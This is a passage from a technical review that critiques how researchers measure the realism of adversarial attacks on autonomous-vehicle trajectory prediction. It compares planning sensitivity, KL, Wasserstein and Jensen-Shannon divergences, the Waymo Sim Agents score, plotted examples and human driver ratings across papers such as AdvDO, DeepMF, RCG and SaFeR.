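The second expression is the sensitivity, apart from a constant weight. In the recording, the middle car goes straight ahead. The attacker moves it 1 m to the left, so its wheels reach the lane marking and it seems about to change lane.

| Position of the middle car | Influence on left neighbour | Influence on right neighbour | Average |
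|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the lane | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 1 m to the left | 0.271 | 0.074 | 0.173 |

The influence on the left neighbour rises by more than 60% and the influence on the right one falls by more than half, but the average rises by only 0.006, or about 3%. Averaging the absolute changes instead would give about 0.10, which much better reflects what the two neighbours experience.

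The result depends on the width of the bell curve, which Ivanovic and Pavone don't state. If the width were 1.5 m, the same drift would raise the average by about 61%. So the same movement could appear trivial or substantial under this measure, depending on one parameter of the cost function.

Changes could also cancel between scenes. $\Delta S$ can be positive or negative, so if an attack makes one vehicle much more influential and another much less so, the average over both can be close to zero. Cao and colleagues don't say whether they take absolute values before averaging, which would prevent this.

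### Different manoeuvres, equal influence

In the three-lane example, moving the car 1 m to the right gives the same average as moving it to the left. The measure cannot distinguish the start of a left lane change from the start of a right one because it records only the size of a vehicle's influence, not its direction.

The sensitivity is also the slope of the cost, not the cost itself. A bell curve is steepest one width from its centre and flattens towards the centre. With a width of 2 m, the slope is about 0.24 both when the centres of two cars side by side are 3 m apart and when they are 1.15 m apart, by which point cars 1.7 m wide have collided. Between these two distances, the cost more than doubles, from 0.32 to 0.85, but the change in sensitivity is about zero.

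Two different manoeuvres can also have equal influence simply because no other road users are nearby. At an empty junction, a car influences no one whether it turns left or goes straight on, although the difference would be obvious to a person looking at the map.

Influence can also change when behaviour doesn't. Ivanovic and Pavone added random errors to the recorded positions of road users and found that planning sensitivity rose roughly in line with the size of the errors, even though the underlying behaviour was the same. This complicates comparisons between attacks, because an attack that displaces positions more may get a higher sensitivity score simply because its paths are noisier. The search attack's 2.33 could partly reflect its jagged paths.

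Opt-end offers another reason for doubt. It fixes the car's state at the moment of the forecast, so the neighbours then face a car at its recorded position and speed, whereas Opt-init lets the car arrive somewhere else. Yet Opt-end's sensitivity change is 1.12, not far below Opt-init's 1.34. If Cao and colleagues applied the formula to the observed histories, as the printed formula indicates, much of the score must come from the car's earlier positions. Those positions affect a prediction model's forecast, but they no longer affect how a neighbour should drive because the car has already left them.

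### Who counts as a neighbour

The 5 m radius is very small for traffic. If positions refer to vehicle centres, two cars 4.5 m long that are 5 m apart in the same lane have only half a metre between their bumpers. The radius therefore includes cars alongside in the next lane, but usually not the car behind, whose driver would have to respond to sudden braking. In the left-turn recordings, it also excludes the oncoming car, whose path the turning driver's decision affects most. At the moment of the forecast, that car can only just stop before the junction, so at any normal speed it is well over 5 m away.

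On a quiet road, there may be no neighbours within the radius, in which case $m$ is zero and the average is undefined. The appendix doesn't explain how such scenes were handled. If Cao and colleagues left them out, their results describe only vehicles with others nearby. If they counted the change as zero, attacks on isolated vehicles lower the overall average, however much those vehicles' behaviour changed.

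A fixed radius also makes the average jump. Suppose one neighbour is 3 m away and another 5.1 m away. If the altered car moves 20 cm towards the second, that neighbour enters the average and $m$ goes from one to two. With the same bell curve of width 2 m, the second neighbour contributes only about 0.06, so including it lowers the average sharply even if the influence on the first neighbour stays the same. Using the same set of neighbours for both paths would avoid this.

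The cost function may not suit some neighbours. Ivanovic and Pavone learned it from the human driver of the recording car, who wants to stay near the centre of a lane. A pedestrian does not have that aim, and a lorry driver needs more space than a car driver. As printed, both closeness terms also use only the nearest road user, so the adversarial car has no influence on a neighbour who has someone else closer by, such as a pedestrian walking in a group. Ivanovic and Pavone may have evaluated road users one at a time in practice, since their method does pick out whole groups.

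### Agreement with the curve measures

Cao and colleagues describe the results of the five curve similarity measures as consistent with the change in sensitivity. All six measures place the search attack furthest from the original. Sensitivity, time warping, Fréchet distance, area and curve length place Opt-init second furthest and Opt-end closest. Partial curve mapping reverses these two AdvDO variants, but they differ by only 0.0001, which is effectively a tie.

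This is weaker support than it seems, because three attacks can be ranked in only six orders. A measure that ranked them at random would match the sensitivity order one time in six and put the search attack last one time in three. The agreement among the five measures would be more convincing if they were independent, but all five compare the same pairs of paths, and their scores generally rise as the paths move apart.

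The three attacks are also closely related. Opt-init and Opt-end are the same method with a different point held fixed, and all three alter the same recordings to raise the same model's forecast error. They differ in how far and how abruptly they move the car. This difference alone could produce the common ordering, because larger and rougher displacements raise both the curve scores and, as the experiment with random errors showed, planning sensitivity. The ratios fit this explanation. The search attack's sensitivity change is 2.1 times Opt-end's, and its time-warping score is 1.9 times as high. For Opt-init and Opt-end, both ratios are 1.2. With only three attacks, the match might be a coincidence.

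Sensitivity is worth its extra complexity only if it ranks pairs correctly where distance gets them wrong, for example when comparing the car that begins to turn at a junction with the one that drives straight across slightly faster. If the measures agreed perfectly, the simpler curve measures would be enough. Researchers could test this by computing both kinds of score for each of the 150 scenes, picking out the scenes where they disagree most, and asking drivers which altered path shows different behaviour. Cao and colleagues publish only the averages, so these disagreements cannot be seen in their results.

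### Later use of the measure

Few other attack researchers have used the sensitivity measure, and it does not appear in the experiments of the next paper by Cao's team, *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The team, which included all five AdvDO researchers, trained prediction models to resist attacks. They limited the attacks to 0.5 m or 1 m and evaluated them by displacement errors, missed forecasts and forecasts that leave the road.

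*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) covers 17 papers, including AdvDO, but doesn't list sensitivity among its six performance measures. It repeats AdvDO's warning that a large ADE need not lead to a concrete consequence such as a collision. Schumann and colleagues adopted AdvDO's idea of changing the controls, but none of their eight measures concerns influence on other road users. Yin and colleagues judge their altered paths by maximum acceleration and by eye, and Li and colleagues rely on small perturbations and a vehicle model.

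None of these papers argues against the measure. Convenience may explain the use of displacement, which requires only two paths, while sensitivity also requires a learned cost, a map and the surrounding traffic. The measure still lacks an independent test of whether it tracks changes in behaviour.

*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) extends the broader idea of judging forecasts by their consequences. It trains prediction models to be most accurate where errors would most affect the car's controls. One version changes the predictions, runs the planner again and uses the resulting change in the controls as the weight in training. A similar calculation could improve on AdvDO's measure. It would plan each neighbour's path twice, once around the original vehicle and once around the altered one, and measure how far apart the two plans are. Increases and decreases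 could not cancel out, and the measure would distinguish a swerve to the left from one to the right. However, it would depend on a particular planner, which Ivanovic and Pavone wanted to avoid.

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, raise a different objection to planning-aware metrics. They tested prediction models in a traffic simulator and found no strong correlation between ADE on a fixed dataset and how well the car drove. Driving performance did correlate strongly with errors measured while the car was driving on the model's own forecasts. Forecasts change what the self-driving car does, and other drivers respond, but in a recording their responses are fixed. Planning-aware metrics computed on recordings therefore miss these responses. So does AdvDO's measure, which compares the altered vehicle with neighbours who follow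 their recorded paths even when they would have braked or moved over.

More recent evidence gives more support to measures that take the driving task into account. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares scores computed on recordings with performance in a simulator, where the car's actions affect what happens next. Displacement error had a statistically non-significant rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score. A composite planning score reached a correlation of 0.90 across eight driving systems, although one system fell from third place on recordings to fifth in the simulator. Both scores assess the self-driving car's own plan, so the result supports task-aware measures of attack strength more than the use of influence to detect a change in another driver's behaviour.

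## Comparison with statistics of human driving

Studies that generate whole conflicts usually compare the adversary with human drivers in general, because its manoeuvre is meant to differ from the recording. They calculate how far the distribution of its accelerations, speeds or turning rates is from that of recorded drivers. A close match, known as distributional realism, means that people do drive with these accelerations or speeds, but a particular driver's behaviour may still have changed.

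### Two ways to compare distributions

Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the shares of values that fall into each of a set of bins. With $P_i$ for the share of generated values in bin $i$ and $Q_i$ for the human share,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

It is zero when the shares are identical. It also depends on the order, so $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ and $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ usually differ.

Wasserstein distance treats the two distributions as heaps of sand and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. For a single quantity such as acceleration, it equals the area between the two cumulative curves $F_P$ and $F_Q$, which give the share of values at or below $x$:

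$$W(P,Q) = \int \lvert F_P(x) - F_Q(x)\rvert\,dx .$$

Suppose human drivers brake at 2 m/s² in 10% of time steps, hold their speed in 80% and accelerate at 2 m/s² in 10%. In set A, vehicles brake and accelerate twice as often. In sets B and C, they brake and accelerate as often as human drivers, but they brake at 3 m/s² in B and at 8 m/s², an emergency stop, in C.

| Generated set | Kullback-Leibler divergence from human driving | Wasserstein distance (m/s²) |
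|---|---|---|
| A: 20% at −2, 60% at 0, 20% at +2 | 0.105 | 0.4 |
| B: 10% at −3, 80% at 0, 10% at +2 | infinite | 0.1 |
| C: 10% at −8, 80% at 0, 10% at +2 | infinite | 0.6 |

The Wasserstein distance for C is 0.6 m/s², which is 10% of the 6 m/s² gap between −8 and −2. The divergence is infinite for both B and C because each has values in a bin that contains no human values, and it does not depend on how far away that bin is. The usual fix is to assign a tiny share to every empty bin, but the result then depends on the share chosen. B and C both score about 0.46 with a share of 0.001 and about 1.15 with a share of 0.000001.

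Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M).$$

With base-2 logarithms, the measure ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for non-overlapping ones. B and C both score 0.1, so it still cannot distinguish slightly firmer braking from an emergency stop.

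### Same statistics, different behaviour

Every distance and divergence above can be exactly zero even when all the drivers have changed their behaviour. For example, four drivers approach four pedestrian crossings at 10 m/s. Pedestrians are waiting at two of the crossings, and the drivers there brake at 2.5 m/s² and stop after four seconds. The other two drive on. If the drivers swap manoeuvres, the cars facing pedestrians drive on and may hit someone, while the other two stop at empty crossings. The distributions of speed and acceleration are unchanged, with half of the accelerations still at −2.5 m/s² and half at zero.

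A single driver's behaviour can also change while the distribution of accelerations stays the same. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds and then accelerates at 2 m/s² for two seconds, perhaps to let someone cross. It slows to 6 m/s, returns to 10 m/s and covers 32 m. If an attacker reverses the order, the car speeds up to 14 m/s, returns to 10 m/s and covers 48 m.

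Extra features help only if they capture the information that the original statistics lost. In the first example, one would have to record acceleration together with the presence of a pedestrian. In the second, the distribution of speeds would reveal the change, because one driver was always at or below 10 m/s and the other at or above it.

### Accelerations in DeepMF

The 2024 *DeepMF* study by Li and colleagues reported path distances and also compared accelerations. Its baselines included three versions of an older approach that adjusts a vehicle's controls, each with a different search method. In the results below, the tested car replayed its recorded path.

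| Method | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 11.73 | 15.27 |
| STRIVE | 8.79 | 8.77 |
| Genetic search | 2.26 | 2.92 |
| Random search | 1.32 | 4.32 |
| Bayesian search | 1.19 | 3.06 |
| DeepMF | 1.14 | 1.02 |

DeepMF ranks first and Zhang and colleagues' attack ranks last on both measures, but the order of the methods in between differs. Genetic search is second by Wasserstein distance and fourth by divergence. The paper doesn't specify the bins, how empty bins are handled or the order of the two distributions, any of which could change the divergences.

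A vehicle can have a low divergence and still drive abnormally, because it can accelerate gently in the wrong place. Random search's divergence of 1.32 is close to DeepMF's 1.14, but in the scenario that Li and colleagues illustrate, its vehicle attacks from the opposite side of the lane, which they describe as a departure from normal driving.

The statistics are also a poor guide to the outcome. One version of DeepMF plans the whole attack at the start, and another replans every second. Replanning made the adversary accelerate more like a human driver, reducing the Wasserstein distance from 1.97 to 1.02, but it also raised the collision rate from 88% to 93%. The crashes were gentler, though, as the relative speed at impact fell from 5.70 to 4.22 m/s.

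### Crashes as a guide in RCG

In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to make adversaries behave like drivers in real crashes. They extracted the paths of 385 road users from surveillance video of about 144 crash scenes, and used them to refine a learned representation of driving in which unsafe manoeuvres lie near one another. For each adversary, a prediction model proposes 32 paths. The method keeps the six that pass closest to the tested car, then selects the one nearest to known unsafe driving. They added this step to two earlier generators, CAT and SEAL.

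Realism was measured by Wasserstein distance from the recorded paths of the same vehicles, separately for yaw (the turning of the car) and acceleration. The last column shows how often the tested cars completed their drive.

| Scenarios | Yaw distance | Acceleration distance | Tested cars' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, normal | 0.134 | 0.032 | 55.5% |
| CAT | 0.136 | 0.291 | 32.1% |
| CAT with crash-based selection | 0.135 | 0.281 | 39.2% |
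| SEAL | 0.135 | 0.160 | 33.2% |
| SEAL with crash-based selection | 0.135 | 0.117 | 39.1% |

The yaw distance is practically the same for the attacks as for unmodified scenes, so it is useless for telling them apart. The paper doesn't explain why the distance for unmodified scenes is 0.134, when one would expect it to be near zero.

The methods differ on acceleration. Crash-based selection cut SEAL's distance from human driving by 27% but CAT's by only 3%. Even the best result is more than three times the distance for unmodified scenes. The more realistic scenarios were also easier for the tested cars, so some of the improvement may come from milder attacks.

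Stoler and colleagues call these distances a "rough proxy" for low-level realism that misses important aspects of how vehicles interact, so they also compared the types of conflict. With crash-based selection, SEAL produced more near misses and glancing impacts and fewer side-on collisions.

Unlike the original SEAL evaluation, their evaluation does not penalise an adversary for leaving the road. They argue that drivers in real crashes often leave the road, and that doing so need not make a dangerous scenario implausible. This seems right for a driver who swerves to avoid a collision, but it would be a weak reason not to penalise one who crosses a pavement to reach the tested car. Neither of the two distances would distinguish between these drivers.

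### Likely actions in SaFeR

*SaFeR* enforces realism during the search. A traffic model trained on recorded driving assigns a probability to each of 3,969 possible actions (63 accelerations combined with 63 turning rates). The adversary takes whichever of the 20 most probable actions brings it closest to the tested car, unless a second model predicts that a collision would become unavoidable.

The SaFeR paper scores realism by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the adversary and the recorded vehicle, where zero means the distributions are identical. On Waymo scenes, SaFeR scored 0.161 for speed and 0.499 for acceleration. The four competing methods scored 0.197 to 0.259 for speed and 0.508 to 0.614 for acceleration. SaFeR did best on both, but its lead on acceleration was only 0.009, and its acceleration score is still far from zero. If the logarithms are to base 2, two distributions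 would score about 0.5 when half of their probability coincides and the rest does not overlap at all.

The most informative experiment varied the number of permitted actions.

| Permitted actions | Collision rate | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 0.517 | 0.796 |

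Raising the limit from 20 to 50 actions triples the speed divergence but adds only about three percentage points to the collision rate, so 20 is a sensible limit. Raising it from 10 to 20 makes collisions almost four times as common, and the vehicle goes from usually avoiding a crash to usually having one, but neither divergence changes much.

SaFeR argues that an action from the model's top 20 is inherently realistic. This may be true of one action but not of a long series. Suppose that at each half-second the model gives a 10% chance to the actions that take the adversary towards the tested car. The chance of eight such actions in a row would then be one in a hundred million. In practice the chance of each further action should rise once the adversary has begun to drift, because the model takes the past into account, but the top-20 limit doesn't check the probability of the whole path.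 A fixed number of actions is also a crude boundary. On an empty straight road, the twentieth most likely action may be very unlikely, while at a busy junction the twenty-first may be almost as likely as the first.

### More than 160 metrics

The results of DeepMF, RCG and SaFeR cannot be compared with one another because each study chose its own quantities and formulas. Metrics also vary across the rest of the field. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) surveys 91 studies and counts more than 160 evaluation metrics, which it groups under six aspects of quality. One of these is realism, which includes both measures of similarity to recorded data and checks against common sense.

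Studies also differ in the human driving they use for comparison. In the same survey, 12 studies used nuScenes in their evaluation, 11 used Waymo's motion dataset and six used highD, which consists of drone recordings of German motorways. A car that stops every minute would be ordinary in Boston but very strange on a German motorway, so its realism score would depend on the dataset.

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* compares itself with 11 earlier surveys and concludes that they generally lack a dedicated review of how researchers evaluate simulations of mixed traffic.

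### The Sim Agents score

Waymo's *Sim Agents*, a public challenge for models that simulate traffic, provides the closest thing to a common standard. A model receives a map and one second of recorded movement, and produces 32 different versions of the next eight seconds for everyone in the scene. Only one future was recorded, so the score measures how probable that future is according to the 32 simulated ones, rather than comparing two full distributions.

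The current version of the score, from 2025, uses ten features in three groups:

- Motion (kinematic): speed, turning rate, acceleration and the rate at which turning changes.
- Interaction: collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision.
- Map: leaving the road, distance to the road edge and running a red light.

For each road user and feature, the simulated values form a histogram, and the likelihood is the share of them in the bin that contains the recorded value. If the recorded car was travelling at 9 m/s and 16 of the 32 simulated versions fall in the same speed bin, the likelihood is 0.5. If the recorded car had no collision and the simulated car collides in two of the 32 versions, the likelihood is 30/32, or 0.94. With $L_j$ for the average likelihood of feature $j$ and $w_j$ for its weight, the final score is

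$$\text{score} = \sum_j w_j L_j .$$

Using a separate histogram for each road user in each scene is stricter than pooling all drivers, because swapping the manoeuvres of the four drivers at the crossings would lower the score.

Exchanging the order of braking and accelerating might not change the acceleration likelihood. Waymo describes a separate estimate for each time step, but Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, examined the code and found that it pools all the time steps of a simulation. A car that brakes and then accelerates back to 10 m/s would then have the same acceleration likelihood as one that accelerates first and then brakes back to 10 m/s, and only other features could separate them.

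Pooling is also part of the reason a perfect simulation scores below 1. If a car spends half its time in each of two speed bins, each bin gets a likelihood of only 0.5, even when the simulation copies the car exactly. Cornelisse, who trains driving models at New York University, submitted the recorded paths, repeated 32 times, and scored 0.820. Random driving scored 0.454, so the useful range covers less than half of the scale from 0 to 1.

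Collisions and leaving the road account for half of the total weight in the version Cornelisse tested, and both features record only whether the event happened at all in a simulation. Adding one collision to each of the 32 simulations lowered the score from 0.820 to 0.57, while adding a collision at every time step of a single simulation hardly changed it.

Errors in the recordings make comparisons with human driving less reliable. In 5,000 Waymo scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths appear to include a collision and 16.3% appear to leave the road. Cornelisse regards the collisions as almost certainly labelling mistakes. A model has to reproduce these apparent events to score well. Cornelisse tested a driver that followed the recorded paths exactly but never collided or left the road. It scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

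SaFeR's traffic model scored 0.773 on Waymo scenes, with 0.480 for motion, 0.825 for interaction and 0.873 for the map. This is a good result, but it applies only to the model's ordinary traffic. It does not cover the later step in which a search creates the adversary by picking the most threatening of the likely actions.

### A better score and worse driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared driving models' Sim Agents scores with how well the models drove. The paper's own models learned by self-play, driving among copies of themselves in simulation. They were rewarded for reaching a destination and penalised for collisions and for leaving the road. One version also had to stay close to a model of human driving built from 30 minutes of recordings. The comparison model, SMART, learned by imitating the driving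 in Waymo's full training set.

In the driving test, each model controlled one car in each of 10,000 scenes, while the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths. A model succeeded in a scene if its car reached the destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Model | Sim Agents score | Success | Collisions | Collisions at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.755 | 65.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
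| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.725 | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Self-play alone | 0.680 | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% |

SMART, the model with the highest realism score, had the most collisions and by far the lowest success rate. The success rates probably overstate the advantage of the self-play models, which receive the destination as an input, whereas SMART was designed to continue traffic realistically. The collision rates are a fairer comparison, and SMART's is more than double that of the self-play model with human data. Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that statistical similarity to human driving does not guarantee safety or competence.

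The score still had some value, however. Cars trained by self-play alone rushed, reaching their destinations in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for the version with human data. They also drove through narrow gaps. Their low score came largely from speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object, the features that should reveal rushing and close passes. The score seems better at detecting an odd driving style than at ranking models that already drive plausibly.

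### Rare but real driving

Researchers disagree about how realism scores should treat dangerous driving, which is rare and therefore unlike average driving. If one driver in 10,000 pulls out in front of oncoming traffic at a certain junction, a generator whose adversary does this every time has a Kullback-Leibler divergence from human driving of ln 10,000, or about 9.2. This is a poor realism score, even though the generator's purpose is to produce real dangers like this one on demand.

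With unlimited data, the score could at least distinguish rare manoeuvres from absurd ones. A manoeuvre that one driver in a billion would make has a divergence of 20.7. But a recording of 1,000 cars at the junction would probably contain neither kind, so both would fall into empty bins and get the same score.

This problem is severe for the Sim Agents score. If the recorded vehicle didn't crash and the adversary crashes in every simulation, the collision feature alone lowers the score by about a quarter of a point, as in Cornelisse's experiment, no matter how humanlike the driving was before the impact.

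Dropping the realism requirement would not solve the problem either. A search for collisions produces less realistic driving when it is given more freedom, as the jump in SaFeR's divergences at 50 permitted actions shows. If a tested car fails to avoid a vehicle that moves in a way no human would drive, the failure is weak evidence about the car's safety on the road.

Cornelisse proposes scoring safety separately from human-likeness and treating collisions and leaving the road as hard limits in normal driving. An adversary can't have a hard limit on collisions, but the separation still makes sense because one can judge how the vehicle moves without considering whether it crashes. RCG and SaFeR already do this when they compare only accelerations and speeds or turning.

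Comparison with statistics of human driving can miss dangerous behaviour because dangerous drivers often move normally. Stoler and colleagues labelled 117 manoeuvres in their crash videos as unsafe, and in 83 of these the road user did nothing. A cyclist who keeps riding at constant speed into a crossing car has ordinary accelerations. The behaviour is dangerous because of the car, which the statistics of the cyclist's motion leave out.

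Comparing adversaries with drivers in real crashes would be fairer than comparing them with all drivers. RCG uses crash data to help choose its adversaries but measures their realism against ordinary recorded drivers. Its crash data may be too sparse and imprecise for measuring realism. Software estimated the paths and distances from single fixed cameras, and small errors in position become large errors in acceleration. Stoler and colleagues also left out crashes that nobody could have avoided, so the data is not a representative sample of how people crash.

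For small alterations to a recorded path, these statistics mainly detect impossible motion. They would detect the position attack in the left-turn experiment, whose average acceleration was about a hundred times that of the recorded drivers. A car that creeps forward by 25 cm while waiting at a roundabout would go undetected, because drivers often do this.

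## Visual inspection and ratings by drivers

A reader can see from a drawing of the roundabout whether the car is waiting at the entry or already entering. Most attack papers include such drawings, and a few also report drivers' opinions of the altered paths. Both methods use human judgement directly, whereas the computed measures only approximate it. The value of both methods depends on which cases people look at and what they are asked.

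### What a plot adds to a number

A maximum displacement of 0.9 m gives only the size of an alteration. A plot of the path on a map also shows which way the car moved, which lane it was in and who was beside it. If the plot has a dot for every recorded position, a reader can see when the altered path leaves the original and, from the spacing of the dots, whether the car was slowing down. Distance ranks the two cars at the junction in the wrong order, but they are easy to tell apart on a plot because one path bends towards the side road and the other runs straight on with slightly wider gaps between the dots.

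Small alterations are hard to see in print, though, so a path that looks smooth may be impossible to drive. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 80 m over two seconds of history and six seconds of future. In a printed column 8 cm wide, a metre of road takes up one millimetre, so a shift of 15 cm is about as wide as a thin printed line. At that scale, the position attack from the left-turn experiment would look like a slightly rough line, although its accelerations averaged over 50 m/s².

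Static plots also lose some of the timing. In the give-way example, the car that stops at the line and the car that hesitates and then rolls across it leave dots in the same three places. Their plots look identical, but a video would show the difference.

### AdvDO's examples

Cao and colleagues use a figure in their main paper to argue that their attack preserves the meaning of the driving, while Zhang and colleagues' search attack often does not. They point to two paths from the search attack. In one, the car turns nearly 90 degrees within a short distance. In the other, a car that had been driving straight swerves left.

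The text puts the sharp turn in the middle row and describes it as dynamically feasible, but the caption puts it in the first row and describes it as infeasible. The caption is probably right, because the turn is meant as an example of unrealistic driving. Calculation would be a better check than visual inspection. A car with a minimum turning radius of 5 m needs almost 8 m of road to turn through 90 degrees, so it could easily make the turn in 10 m but couldn't make it in 4 m.

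The swerve is the more useful example because a limit on acceleration or curvature may not exclude it. If Cao and colleagues kept the search attack's original cap, the car also stayed within 1 m of its recorded positions throughout. Zhang and colleagues require an altered trajectory to represent normal rather than reckless driving, but a gentle swerve could meet that requirement and still be a different manoeuvre.

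The figure compares the search attack with Opt-end. An Opt-end path must finish where the recorded one did, so it is unlikely to look like a new manoeuvre. Opt-init has no such restriction, and the paper's main results on attack strength come from it. Neither this figure nor the longer one in the supplement shows an Opt-init path beside a search path, so the visual evidence for realism comes from a comparison with the weaker variant.

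In the supplement, Cao and colleagues also show one scenario from the older generator STRIVE, in which the adversary drives on the wrong side of the road to hit the self-driving car. One example is enough because they claim only that STRIVE's scenarios are not always realistic. Showing that a method's scenarios are usually realistic would require many examples and a fair way of choosing them.

### How the supplementary examples were chosen

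Cao and colleagues chose the examples in the longer figure at random, but only from scenes in which the search attack had broken the curvature limit or caused a large change in planning sensitivity. They don't say how large the change had to be. Only about one search trajectory in ten broke the curvature limit, so part of the sample comes from a small minority that makes the search attack look bad.

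This selection is reasonable for showing what the search attack's failures look like. It also provides a little support for the sensitivity measure, because if scenes with a large change in sensitivity look like changes of behaviour, the measure detects some real cases. Learning how many it misses would also require looking at scenes with a small change.

The selected scenes can't show which attack changes behaviour more often. Suppose each attack changes the driver's behaviour in 15 of the 150 validation scenes, and the two sets of scenes are unrelated. If the figure shows ten scenes in which the search attack changed behaviour, Opt-end will have changed it in only about one of them. Opt-end will look ten times better, although both attacks change behaviour equally often. A fair figure would also include scenes in which Opt-end caused its largest changes in sensitivity. Those scenes might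 be informative, since Cao and colleagues mention that Opt-end can also produce large turning rates, though drivable ones.

Selecting examples by curvature favours Opt-end even more, because AdvDO cannot exceed the curvature limit, and only the search attack could produce examples that are bad by that measure.

The chosen scenes may also be unusual in how strong the attacks are. Cao and colleagues write that the search attack causes worse forecasts when its curvature is unlimited, but that Opt-end causes larger errors in average scenes. In their main results, however, average displacement error is slightly higher for the search attack than for Opt-end on all four versions of the prediction models. Opt-end does cause larger errors than the corrected search attack, which obeys realistic limits.

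The figure's design could also influence readers, because its panels name the attack and show the wrong forecast alongside the altered history. If the forecast veers left, a reader may see a leftward drift in the history too. To keep the panels clear, Cao and colleagues also leave out the other vehicles' trajectories in the attack scenarios, which removes context that could explain why a driver moved over or slowed down.

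### Plots in later papers

Yin and colleagues plot two scenarios for SA-Attack, which makes a simulated vehicle drive the altered path again. In the first, SA-Attack's path deviates slightly, joins the recorded future path smoothly and misleads the model, while the search attack has little effect. In the second, which involves a slow vehicle, the search attack produces a jagged path that they call infeasible.

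They comment on how smooth the paths in these plots are and how well they join the future path. Elsewhere, they require an altered trajectory to keep an intent similar to the original, so that the driver can still reach the original destination. A smooth join is some evidence of this, but a path can also stay smooth when the driver's intent changes. No one outside the team rated the paths.

Yin and colleagues report that about 37% of all the search attack's paths had a peak acceleration between 2.15 and 4.17 m/s², which is brisk but possible driving. Only the worst tenth exceeded an ordinary car's limit, so if the jagged path in the second plot is infeasible because of its acceleration, it is one of those.

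Two examples are also too few to show that the better-looking method rarely changes the driver's behaviour. If an attack changed it in one scene out of three, two scenes picked at random would both look fine 44% of the time, while ten would all look fine less than 2% of the time. If the attack changed it in one scene out of ten, ten random scenes would all look fine 35% of the time, and it would take about 30 to bring this below 5%.

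*SaFeR* shows each recorded scenario next to its altered version. This layout suits generated conflicts because readers can see which vehicle the method changed and what that vehicle was doing before, neither of which the paper's divergences show.

### Five drivers and 50 trajectories

Cao and colleagues also showed five licensed drivers 50 adversarial trajectories from AdvDO, drawn on a map with lanes, roads and crosswalks. On average, the drivers judged that 2.2 (±1.3) of the 50 broke traffic rules, which the main paper reports as 4.4% (±2.6).

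If the spread is a standard deviation across the five drivers, they might have objected to 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 trajectories, a total of 11 objections in 250 judgements. The average doesn't show whether they objected to the same trajectories. With those counts, the number that looked illegal to at least one driver could range from four of the 50, if the objections overlapped completely, to eleven (22%), if they didn't overlap at all. A breakdown by trajectory would show whether there were a few clear violations or many doubtful ones.

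The larger problem is that the question was about rule-breaking, which doesn't measure behaviour change. A driver may turn left instead of going straight on, leave a motorway, or stop for a pedestrian without breaking a rule, so a study of rule-breaking would count these changes as successes. The car that begins to turn at the junction would probably pass. To notice the change, the drivers would also have had to see the original path, but the description of the study mentions only the adversarial ones.

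The 4.4% also has no baseline, because the five people didn't rate the original trajectories. Human drivers sometimes cut corners or straddle lines, and recording errors can put a lawful car on the wrong side of a marking. If the same people had objected to 4% of the recorded trajectories, the attack would have added almost nothing. The study also didn't include paths from the search attack, so it can't support Cao and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from their whole analysis, that AdvDO's paths are *more* realistic in behaviour.

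The description leaves out which AdvDO variant produced the 50 trajectories and how they were chosen. The result is best treated as limited evidence that the attack doesn't usually send cars against the traffic or across the pavement. This check is useful because physical limits alone don't rule out either behaviour.

### High scores without a comparison

More recent studies use more raters and show them videos, mostly of generated conflicts. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents ScenGE, a generator that uses a language model to devise a dangerous situation and then adjusts the surrounding traffic to make it worse. In the paper's study, 30 licensed drivers each watched 40 videos in random order and rated them from 1 to 5. The average was 4.765 for plausibility and 4.934 for danger.

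These scores are close to the maximum, but the drivers saw no real traffic or videos from other generators for comparison. The drivers may have been generous, or may have judged whether such a situation could ever happen rather than whether the road users moved naturally.

*SafeGen* (2026) compares its method, which generates videos of a pedestrian coming into conflict with the car, with ScenGE. Thirty licensed drivers sat in a simulator with a 210-degree display and watched ten adversarial scenarios mixed with 40 ordinary driving segments, without knowing when a dangerous one would come. They rated SafeGen's scenarios as more realistic and more threatening than ScenGE's. They said ScenGE's pedestrians moved rigidly and its events unfolded unnaturally.

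The earlier drivers may still have been right. SafeGen adapted ScenGE to pedestrian conflicts and prerecorded video, which may have made it look worse than the original. The drivers in the comparison also rated whole scenes, so SafeGen's more lifelike images could have raised its realism score. Still, a method can get almost full marks when rated alone and look stiff beside a competitor, so a score without a comparison is weak evidence of realism.

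### Thirty drivers and twelve videos

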